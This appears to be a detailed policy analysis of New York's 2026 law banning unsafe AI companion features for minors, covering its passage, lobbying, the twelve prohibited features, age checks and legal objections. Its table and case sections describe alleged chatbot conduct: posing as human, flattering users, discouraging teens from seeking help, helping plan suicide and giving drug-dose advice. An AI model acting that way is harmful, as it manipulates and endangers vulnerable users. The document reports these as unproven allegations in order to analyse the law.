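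If the summary is right, members mostly asked Bores practical questions, such as how a company could recognise a minor without government identification and whether the bill covered household devices and customer-service chatbots. He answered that one of the age checks must not depend on government identification and that whether the law applied to a product would depend on what it does. When some members worried about the size of the penalties, he told them that many cases would probably end in settlements. Explaining his vote, he reportedly said that companies that cannot make chatbots safe for children should not offer them to children.

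## From passage to signature, June to October 2026

Hochul signed the bill 145 days after the Assembly passed it, and the text did not change in that time. Any influence the children's deaths had on the wording therefore came before June. After that, the deaths served as reasons for her to sign. It is less certain whether she and the legislators agreed to change the law later.

### How a bill reaches the governor in New York

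In New York, a bill that has passed both houses stays with the legislature until one house formally delivers it to the governor. She then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and if she does neither, it becomes law without her signature. The *2026 legislative summary* (2026) from the New York State Association of Counties (NYSAC) lists "awaiting delivery to the Governor" as a separate stage.

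In practice, the governor largely decides when the ten days begin, because legislators usually hold a bill until she asks for it. She asks for bills in batches. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) describes a batch of 61 that Hochul called up in November, of which she signed 40 and vetoed 21. The legislature passed 759 bills in 2026, so this system spreads the work over half a year and gives her time to bargain. *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026), a review of the backlog on 2 September, reports that Hochul spoke of a long process of deciding which bills to take first.

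Press reports don't give the date on which the chatbot bill reached Hochul, but the ten-day limit, counted back from 28 October and leaving out two Sundays, means it was no earlier than Friday 16 October. Hochul has used the full ten days before. According to Plural Policy, a bill-tracking service, another technology bill passed in June 2025, reached her on 8 December and became law on 19 December, the tenth day.

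Hochul therefore formally had the chatbot bill for 12 days at most, not since June. But her staff could study it from the day it passed, and lobbyists were writing to her about it by 1 July, so she had almost five months to decide whether to sign it.

The wait from passage in June to signature in October was not especially long by Albany's standards. The bill became the 368th law of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). On 9 November, Lewis's *Here's where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul* (2026) listed it as signed while other prominent bills were still pending.

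### Whether Hochul obtained any changes

A New York governor has to sign or veto a bill like this one as the legislature passed it. But she can sign on the condition that legislators promise to pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes the new law on terms they have agreed with her. They usually pass it early the next year. So a bill can be signed unchanged even though the governor and legislators have already agreed to rewrite it.

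There is no doubt about the signed text, because the main terms that Yanes, ABC News and LaCasse reported at the signing match the 1 June print of the bill. These terms include the twelve kinds of feature, the maximum penalty and the start date.

All three hints of a side agreement come from Bot Mutiny, a small website. The first is an "approval memo.6" listed on the Senate's page for the bill. An approval memo is a note the governor issues when she signs. Governors often use these notes to record a chapter amendment, though they can also use them to explain how they read a law. If Hochul's office numbers them in order, this was only the sixth in 368 laws, so she probably had something particular to put in writing. Bot Mutiny did not read the memo. The other two hints are the start date of 1 June 2027 in a news report and the governor's promise, in her press release, of restrictions only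 "in the coming months".

An agreement to delay the start by five months would explain all three, but a routine memo, a reporter's mistake and a vaguely worded release would explain them equally well. Until the memo or a new bill shows otherwise, the date in the law is 1 January.

A major rewrite is much less likely. The sponsors praised the law without reservation when Hochul signed it, and the Associated Press still listed flattery and personal opinions among the banned features that day. An amendment would also come late, because the legislature opens its 2027 session on 6 January, five days after the law takes effect. If legislators did postpone the start, it would be to help companies that need time to build age checks, not because of any of the children's cases.

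### The RAISE Act, which Hochul had rewritten

Less than a year earlier, Hochul had used chapter amendments to rewrite another AI law, the RAISE Act. It requires developers of the most advanced AI models to draw up safety plans and report threatening incidents to regulators within 72 hours. Andrew Gounardes sponsored the act in the Senate, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly, where he later sponsored the chatbot bill.

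Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the governor's proposed amendments as a complete rewrite. She treated them as her best offer, legislators could not accept them, and talks stalled for a while. Legislative leaders then got some provisions strengthened. Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that the two sides agreed on the revised bill on 19 December 2025 and that Hochul signed the act that day. The legislature passed the changes in the new year, and New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026) lists them as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.

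Technology lobbyists had argued that state AI laws should be uniform. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that they negotiated changes to bring the act closer to SB 53, California's law on the same subject. Hochul presented the similarity as an advantage and said the two states had created "a unified benchmark".

The chatbot bill differed in ways that may have protected it. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes that session's AI bills as a shift from regulating developers to regulating particular uses of AI. A child confiding in a chatbot is easier to picture than a safety plan for an advanced model. The attorney general's office had also helped write the bill, and in May legislators had removed the right to sue from it, so companies had one less major objection to take to the governor.

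### The campaigns to sign or veto the bill

What had happened to the RAISE Act was a warning to the bill's advocates. On 5 June, within hours of the Assembly vote, The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, called on Hochul to sign the bill "as passed". Its director, Sacha Haworth, said the industry had "killed or gutted" chatbot bills in one state after another that year. By the group's count, more than 20 organisations and over 300 New York mental health practitioners had endorsed the bill.

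Haworth also said that the industry had not written the law. That is a fair description of the drafting, but it omits that legislators removed the right to sue after business groups objected to it. Haworth praised the legislators for standing "with families" and said chatbots were driving young people to suicide, but did not name a case or mention that the companies dispute this.

Common Sense Media's statement that day came closer to describing particular cases. James Steyer said a chatbot could quickly turn from a "homework helper" into a sexualised relationship "or even a suicide coach". His description of a single chatbot combines details from separate cases. The homework and the coaching match the Raines' account of their son's death, and the sexualised relationship matches the complaints against Character.AI.

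On 1 July, CCIA (2026) asked Hochul to veto the bill. The trade association repeated its June arguments about vague terms, older teenagers and the untested 2025 law. It warned that the bill would in effect eliminate personalised AI tutoring and some special education tools, and could push minors towards companion apps run from abroad. It also pointed out that most leading companies had committed to the best practices for online safety in a 2025 international standard. CCIA said it shared the concern about children's safety, but its letter doesn't mention any child's death or answer the families' allegations.

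As in June, CCIA objected to wording that legislators had already replaced, which made its letter less persuasive. It asked only for a veto, although its proposal to cover children under 13 instead of all minors could have been the basis for a chapter amendment. Hochul did not adopt that proposal in her remarks at the signing.

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, also opposes the law. It calls the law deeply flawed and argues that its vague language raises First Amendment concerns (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*).

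Bereaved families seem to have made no public appeal to Hochul between June and the signing. Maria Raine had campaigned publicly in Albany in May, and the statement from her and her husband that the press quoted came after Hochul had signed. The California mother's letter may have been a private appeal, but in the published accounts Hochul did not say when she received it or whether the mother had asked her to sign the bill. If it arrived over the summer, it is the only known case of a family's story reaching her while she was deciding.

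Gonzalez argued publicly for the chatbot bill one last time on 13 October, two weeks before the signing, in the opinion piece *New York still needs more AI regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026). The piece paired the bill with one on data centres, and the summary above it said it was "now up to Gov. Kathy Hochul to sign them".

### What Hochul said in August

Hochul sounded like a supporter well before October. In Grabien's August clip *‘Save Them from That’*, she offered to send New York's laws to anyone in the federal government who wanted to see them. She said the state had been working for years on everything "from banning access to AI chatbots" to stopping companies from profiting from children's personal data.

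New York had no such general ban in August, because the 2025 law allows minors to use AI companions. Hochul may have been thinking of the bill she had not yet signed, or speaking loosely.

Her reason in August was also different. She said that young people's first relationship was no longer with a human being and "we have to save them from that". She did not mention a death in this clip. Her open letter of November 2025 had raised a similar concern about young people's social development. Hochul therefore objected to chatbots as friends even apart from the deaths, and the law's bans on simulated friendship and romance directly address that objection. In October she put the deaths first, which gave the same bans a more urgent justification.

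### California's laws of September 2026

In September, before Hochul signed New York's law, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a chatbot law and a law that forbids social media platforms from using addictive features with children under 16. Brinsa identifies the chatbot law as SB 1119. LaCasse calls it Senate Bill 3001, but this appears to be a mistake, because that is the number of a Hawaii bill mentioned in the same article.

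Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the California law requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children every year and publish the results. Developers must also show what they did to remove those risks and let independent auditors check whether they are complying. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that the law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour and requires better parental controls.

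California generally asks operators to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, as Brinsa explains, so a company can defend itself by showing what it tested and fixed. New York lists behaviours that a chatbot must not show to a minor and does not offer a comparable defence. If a chatbot told a 14-year-old that it loved her, the argument in California would be largely about the precautions the company took, while in New York it would start with the message itself. However, New York does not require companies to look for dangers that nobody has complained about yet, which California's assessments and audits may uncover.

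In 2025, technology companies had persuaded Hochul that New York's rules for advanced models should resemble California's, and California's chatbot law let them make the same argument about chatbots from September 2026. LaCasse reports that 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July and that the differences between them were already causing concern. Hochul still signed a different kind of law from California's. Gluck told the Associated Press that other states could take either law as a model when their legislatures meet again in 2027.

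### Eight states sue OpenAI

In mid-October, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults, according to ABC News. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT already had protections for children, Gioino reported. The states' claims were still allegations when Hochul signed the New York law about two weeks later.

These suits show that a state can sue a chatbot company without a special law on chatbots. Most states have general bans on unfair or deceptive business practices, and New York had recently widened its attorney general's powers in this area. But under a general ban, the state has to persuade a court that a chatbot's friendliness or flattery is unfair or deceptive. The 2026 law makes a case much easier to bring, because the attorney general needs to show only that an operator gave one of the listed features to a minor,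 or to a user without a proper age check.

The lawsuits may have affected when Hochul signed the bill. Around the middle of October, the states sued, several families filed new complaints and Gonzalez published her appeal. Hochul received the bill no earlier than October 16. But the coming election and Common Sense Media's summit could alone explain the signing date.

### The AI bill that Hochul vetoed in November

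On 20 November, Hochul vetoed another AI bill that Gonzalez had sponsored, this time with Assemblymember Clyde Vanel. According to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026), it would have required AI platforms to warn users that the information they receive may be inaccurate. Gonzalez and Vanel had introduced the bill after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several state legislators, including both of them.

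The legislature had passed this bill almost unanimously too. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies had warned Hochul that it might be unconstitutional, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied her. She wrote that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but that the bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and would have applied to artistic work that nobody takes as fact.

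Near-unanimous votes therefore did not guarantee her signature, and she was willing to act on a free-speech objection. Tech:NYC raises a similar objection to the chatbot law, which goes further than a warning label because it restricts what a chatbot may write. However, the chatbot law protects only minors, and the veto of the warnings bill came after the election. The case for the chatbot bill also included the deaths of children and a grieving mother's letter, while the warnings bill began with false accusations against politicians.

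## Whether the law's rules would have applied to these cases

Hochul said in the news release Yanes quoted that the tragic incidents "should have been prevented". Her law forbids most of what the families say the chatbots did, but only with users in New York and only from January 2027. Sewell Setzer, Juliana Peralta, Adam Raine and Sam Nelson all lived in other states. Nelson, who is probably the Sam on Common Sense Media's list, was also an adult when he died. Testing her claim against the law therefore means imagining the same conversations in New York in 2027.

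### The twelve unsafe features

The signed text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), calls a design feature unsafe if the chatbot does any of the following at any point in a conversation. The letters match the law's clauses.

- (a) It suggests that it is a real or fictional person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions.
- (b) It states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority over them.
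- (c) It presents something as its own opinion or makes an emotional appeal, even if the user asked for it.
- (d) It flatters the user or is sycophantic.
- (e) It brings up the user's emotions unasked, beyond directly answering a message.
- (f) It uses information about the user's health, well-being or personal affairs that the user gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.
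- (g) It misleads minors about being a machine without feelings.
- (h) It simulates companionship or misleads minors in some other way that the attorney general has identified by regulation.
- (i) It endorses, promotes or helps with suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, with illegal drinking or drug-taking, or with the abuse of alcohol or drugs.
- (j) It encourages the user to keep the conversations secret, to withdraw from people, or not to seek help from professionals or appropriate adults.
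- (k) It puts keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety guardrails.
- (l) It produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Clauses (i), (j) and (l) cover messages that could endanger a child whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. Most of the others cover chatbots acting like people, and much of that behaviour would be harmless or even kind in a friend or teacher. The sponsors objected to how companies use this behaviour. According to Brinsa, their memo on the bill describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, to make them feel guilty and stay longer.

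Hochul's press release summarises the features in six groups and, as Bot Mutiny points out, does not mention flattery, personal opinions or engagement. Her public case for the law therefore relied on the clauses most closely related to the deaths. The clauses she left out have drawn some of the strongest objections.

### Matching the allegations to the clauses

The table sets the families' main allegations beside the clauses. No court has found any of these allegations to be true.

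| Alleged behaviour | Case | Clause | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posed as a human character or insisted it was real | Sewell | (a), (g) | Well |
| Acted as a friend, romantic partner or therapist | Sewell, Juliana, Adam | (b) | Well |
| Said that it cared about the user | Juliana | (a), (c) | Well |
| Flattered the user | Adam | (d) | Well, but the law does not define flattery |
| Used personal details from earlier conversations | Sewell, Adam | (f) | Well, but the law does not define a session |
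| Discouraged the user from seeking help or letting family find out | Juliana, Adam | (j) | Well |
| Encouraged suicide or helped plan it | Sewell, Adam | (i) | Well for Adam, disputable for Sewell |
| Advised on drug doses and combinations | Sam | (i) | Well, but he was an adult |
| Had sexual conversations with the user | Sewell, Juliana | (l) | Only if the messages were explicit |
| Kept talking despite signs of danger | Adam | (k) | Uncertain |
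| Offered no crisis resources | Juliana | None | The 2025 law covers this |

In a case like Sewell's, the attorney general could avoid the hardest question, which is whether the chatbot's last messages encouraged him to die. His mother reads them that way, but the published lines do not mention death, so clause (i) might not apply to them. Clauses (a) and (b) would apply anyway, because the chatbot, playing a *Game of Thrones* character, had asked a 14-year-old to stay faithful to her.

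The ban on sexual content is narrower than it looks because the law takes its definition of sexually explicit conduct from a federal criminal statute on child sexual abuse images. A kiss or a suggestive remark would probably not meet that definition, although clause (b) would still cover a chatbot that posed as a girlfriend.

Clause (k) may be the weakest. The Business Council calls it "vague and circular", and it does depend on the guardrails the company has chosen. The Raines allege that OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT not to leave conversations about suicide. If a company's rules require the chatbot to keep talking, continuing the conversation does not override any guardrail.

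The 2026 law does not address the main complaint of Juliana's parents, that Hero offered no help when she said she was suicidal. The 2025 law, which remains in force, requires companies to refer users to crisis services. *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*, an analysis by the law firm AGG, notes that the 2025 law defines an AI companion by behaviour such as remembering users and asking about their emotions unprompted. The new law bars or restricts much of this behaviour with minors. A company that removed it could argue that its chatbot was no longer an AI companion and that the company therefore had no duty to refer a suicidal child to crisis services. Legislators presumably did not intend that result, but the new law's text does not rule it out.

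### How the age rule works

The law defines a "covered minor" as a user the operator actually knows to be under 18. By itself, this definition would give companies a reason not to ask users their age. Section 1801 therefore allows an operator to offer a user an unsafe feature only if the user is not a covered minor and the operator has used an approved method to establish this.

If a 15-year-old opens an account and the company does not check her age, the law forbids the company to offer her the unsafe features, even though it does not know she is a minor. The same rule applies to a 40-year-old whose age it has not checked. If an approved check wrongly finds that the girl is an adult, the company may offer her the features until it learns her real age. A company that removes the features for everyone in New York does not have to check anyone's age.

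The Business Council argues that these provisions contradict each other, because a law based on actual knowledge should not require companies to check every user's age. It prefers California's SB 243, an earlier chatbot law whose special rules for children apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. But the check stops companies from deliberately avoiding learning users' ages, and the knowledge standard protects a company whose proper check gave a wrong answer. Fox Rothschild similarly concludes that the law in effect shifts the burden towards checking. The council is right that adults will have to prove their age to use the full version of a chatbot.

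The approved methods come from the SAFE for Kids Act, Article 45 of the General Business Law, which covers social media feeds. The attorney general released final rules for the act on 28 July 2026, but it does not take effect until 25 January 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. The chatbot law takes effect on 1 January, so companies will probably have to follow its own temporary standards for at least the first 24 days.

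The duty to offer more than one method of checking age is one of these temporary standards, although reports of the signing presented it as permanent. Winecoff (2026), in *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, notes that the social media rules generally do not require a choice of methods, although a company that asks for government identification must usually offer an alternative. Unless the attorney general writes separate rules for chatbots, the duty to offer a choice could end within a month.

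The rules don't require a particular technology for checking age. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) describes them as a framework for judging whether a method is accurate, reliable and protective of privacy. In *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026), an executive at Verifymy, an age-checking company, says the company can scan a user's face or look up where an email address has been used. An email address that a mortgage lender or utility company has on file probably belongs to an adult.

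Such checks will make mistakes with older teenagers, who can look much like 18-year-olds. Winecoff says that the rules limit how often a method may pass minors as adults and require an outside body to certify each method every year. But they also let a company presume that a user is an adult if every method it offers gives an inconclusive result and the company does not otherwise know that the user is a minor. That presumption helps adults who lack the right documents, but it could also lead a company to give a 16-year-old like Adam the adult version.

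### A case like Adam's in New York

A 16-year-old in Buffalo who started using ChatGPT for homework in January 2027 and by spring had the conversations that the Raines describe would be a covered user, because he is in New York. ChatGPT would almost certainly be a covered AI companion, because it is a generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language. The exemption for research and technical assistance would not cover ChatGPT, because it applies only to tools that cannot respond on other topics.

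If OpenAI has not checked a minor's age by an approved method, every unsafe feature it offers that minor is illegal. If a check has wrongly passed the minor as an adult, the case depends on whether OpenAI has actual knowledge of the user's age. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. The chatbot law does not define actual knowledge, but according to Mondaq's *AGs Fight to Keep Kids Safe*, the term in New York's social media law includes a minor's own statement of age that the company can reasonably link to the user. By that test, the entry in ChatGPT's memory would probably be enough. OpenAI could argue that a note stored by its software is not something the company knows, and a court would have to decide.

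If the age condition is not met, the attorney general needs to prove only one of several alleged violations. ChatGPT allegedly called Adam its friend (clause b), drew on what it had stored about him (f), asked him not to leave something where his family might find it (j) and helped him plan his death (i). The attorney general could obtain a penalty or a court order to stop the violations without proving that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. She would have to prove that to win damages for his death, because the law allows only damages that a violation caused "directly or indirectly".

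OpenAI's defences in the Raine case would be much weaker under the law. The boy's earlier suicidal thoughts would be relevant to damages but not to whether the company broke the law. More than 100 referrals to crisis services would not excuse a message that discouraged him from getting help, though a judge might set a lower penalty because of them. OpenAI could not rely on its terms of use to hold the boy responsible, since the law voids contract terms that shift liability for a violation to the user.

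The boy's parents could not sue under the law, because legislators removed that right in May, but they could still sue for negligence or a defective product. They could also report the company on a complaints website that the attorney general must run. If the attorney general did not take up their complaint, the law would do little for them.

The penalty is hard to predict because the law sets a maximum of $25,000 per violation without saying what counts as a single violation. If a court treated the boy's whole history with ChatGPT as one violation, the maximum would be $25,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted each unlawful message, and ChatGPT had sent one a day for 100 days, the maximum would be $2.5 million for this user alone. The order to destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data could cost far more, but the attorney general would first have to show that the company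 obtained the data unlawfully.

In a case like Sewell's, she might also try to reach Google. The law's definition of an operator includes affiliates and owners of the business that provides the chatbot. The law also makes affiliated companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably. But Google maintained that it was only an investor and supplier, so she would first have to show that the companies were affiliated.

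### Whether obeying the law would have protected him

A lawsuit comes too late to protect the child it concerns, so prevention depends on companies changing their chatbots before a child is harmed. If OpenAI had followed these rules in 2025, Adam could still have asked ChatGPT about geometry and Spanish verbs, but it could not have told him that it had seen everything and was still his friend, or discussed how to end his life. Perhaps he would have confided in it less and in his family more, but he might also have found another chatbot whose maker ignored the law. Hochul's claim is more convincing about the chatbot's alleged messages than about Adam's death, because nobody can say whether he would have lived.

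The rule on memory could make a chatbot less safe. Brinsa reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. Under clause (f), the chatbot may be unable to use the earlier message to warn the child.

The same problem arises with suicide. Suppose a girl writes on Monday that she wants to die and on Tuesday, in a new session, that she is giving away her things. The second message is alarming because of the first, but the clause forbids the chatbot to use what she said about her mental health the day before, with no exception for safety. Adam's parents complain that OpenAI failed to act on warnings that built up over months. A company could argue that software that monitors conversations for danger is not a feature of the chatbot, but a cautious lawyer might advise against relying on that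 argument. The attorney general could remove much of the doubt by issuing a regulation that says the clause does not cover safety monitoring.

### Users the law does not protect

Once an approved check has shown that a user is 18 or over, none of the twelve clauses applies, including the one on suicide. Sam Nelson was 19 when he died. If he had been using a chatbot in New York in 2027, the ban on facilitating drug abuse would have covered him only until an approved check showed he was an adult. This odd result follows because the law uses the age check to separate adults from children and has no rules for vulnerable adults.

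The law also does not cover users while they are outside New York, because it treats conduct as wholly outside the state if the user is physically elsewhere. A child from Brooklyn would lose the law's protection on a trip to New Jersey. Of the families whose lawsuits were public before the bill, the one in Saratoga County is the clearest example of whom the law is for. Companies may decide to apply New York's rules nationwide because that is simpler than running two versions, but the law does not require it.

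### The objection that the terms are vague

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined, which raised questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa reports that the Forum gives the example of a chatbot telling a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be healthy encouragement or illegal flattery, and it might also be what a frightened child needs to read before the chatbot suggests talking to a parent.

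The Future of Privacy Forum also points to the words "at any point". A language model generates a new reply each time, and its makers cannot predict every sentence. If one unexpected compliment among thousands of replies violates the law, no company can be sure it is complying. A company's best argument would be that the law covers "design features" and that one stray sentence is not a design feature.

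CCIA (2026) complained that businesses cannot determine in advance whether their products comply, and cited the phrase about simulating companionship. The final text partly addresses that example, because clause (h) appears to cover simulated companionship only in forms that the attorney general has identified by regulation, which would give companies notice. Companies get no such notice for flattery, opinions or emotional appeals, which are illegal from the first day. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) asks whether even "That's a smart question" would be allowed, and the text does not make this clear.

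The attorney general can issue rules that settle such questions, and as the only enforcer she can leave trivial cases alone, so absurd lawsuits are unlikely. The objection remains, because companies would depend on the restraint of whoever holds the office. The vagueness matters less for the conduct described in the existing lawsuits, since a company can know that its chatbot should not help a boy plan his death without having a definition of flattery.

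### The objection that it is a ban

The Business Council says the law would effectively be a ban for minors. It gives the example of an AI tutor that says, "I think you did a great job on that answer", which could count as both an opinion and flattery. A tutor that can also chat about other topics does not qualify for the exemption for research tools. The council adds that poorer students, who use AI in place of a private tutor, would lose the most if companies withdrew.

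Formally, the law bans features and leaves minors free to use a chatbot without them. A tutoring chatbot, for example, can mark an answer as correct and explain why without praising the child. But according to Citizen Portal's summary of the Assembly debate, Bores wanted companies to withhold chatbots they could not make safe, which implies that some minors might lose access. How many lose it will depend on whether companies think they can remove flattery reliably. If they doubt it, excluding minors is the cheaper choice, and Character.AI has already made that choice under legal pressure.

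The council also wants a defence for chatbots that clearly disclose that they are AI. That defence would have made the law ineffective in the cases that prompted it. Character.AI displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up, but Sewell still wrote in his journal that he had fallen in love with one of them.

CCIA proposed protecting only children under 13, which would have left out Juliana, Sewell and Adam. The proposal makes more sense for some of the law's clauses than for others. A 17-year-old can probably cope with a chatbot's opinion of a novel, so legislators could have set a lower age for the ban on such opinions. There is no similar reason to let a chatbot encourage a 17-year-old to harm himself.

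### The free-speech objection

When Brinsa described Tech:NYC's First Amendment objection in early November, a lawsuit was still only a possibility.

A challenger would probably begin with the bans on opinions and flattery, because they restrict lawful messages based on their content. The Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors in 2011, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. These decisions suggest that the clause on sexual content is the safest from challenge and that a state needs very strong reasons to keep other lawful expression from minors. New York has such a reason for the clause on suicide, but it would find it harder to justify a ban on flattery such as telling a teenager that his poem is good.

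New York could reply that the law regulates product design rather than speech. Judge Conway accepted a similar distinction in the Garcia case, but only for the app's design, not for what the characters expressed. Most of the law's twelve clauses, however, define a feature by the outputs it generates. If higher courts went further than Conway and held that a chatbot's output is not speech, much of the free-speech objection would disappear.

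Hochul's veto of the bill on accuracy warnings could help someone challenging the chatbot law. Campbell reported that one of Hochul's objections was that the bill would cover artistic content. The chatbot law expressly covers fictional characters, so it also restricts storytelling, though only for users who have not shown that they are adults.

The age checks can also be challenged because they affect adults. NetChoice, a technology trade association, says the state's age rules for social media create a privacy risk for everyone. The chatbot law reduces this risk by requiring companies to delete the data immediately after a check, but an adult who wants to use a chatbot anonymously may still not want a face scan.

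If a court strikes down one clause, the law's severability section keeps the others in force. The ban on promoting suicide could therefore remain even if the ban on flattery were struck down.

### Rules and enforcement since the signing

Two days after the signing, Bot Mutiny found no regulations, enforcement actions or court decisions under the law. The law allowed the attorney general to start writing rules as soon as Hochul signed it, without waiting for January. The July rules on age checks were already final, but they do not define flattery, the length of a session or what counts as one violation.

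Some of the changes companies made before the signing may help them comply. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors removes the product that Sewell and Juliana used, if its age checks work. OpenAI's age prediction may or may not qualify as an approved method. Under the July rules, it would need outside certification each year. Until those rules take effect, OpenAI would have to offer New Yorkers at least one other way to show their age.
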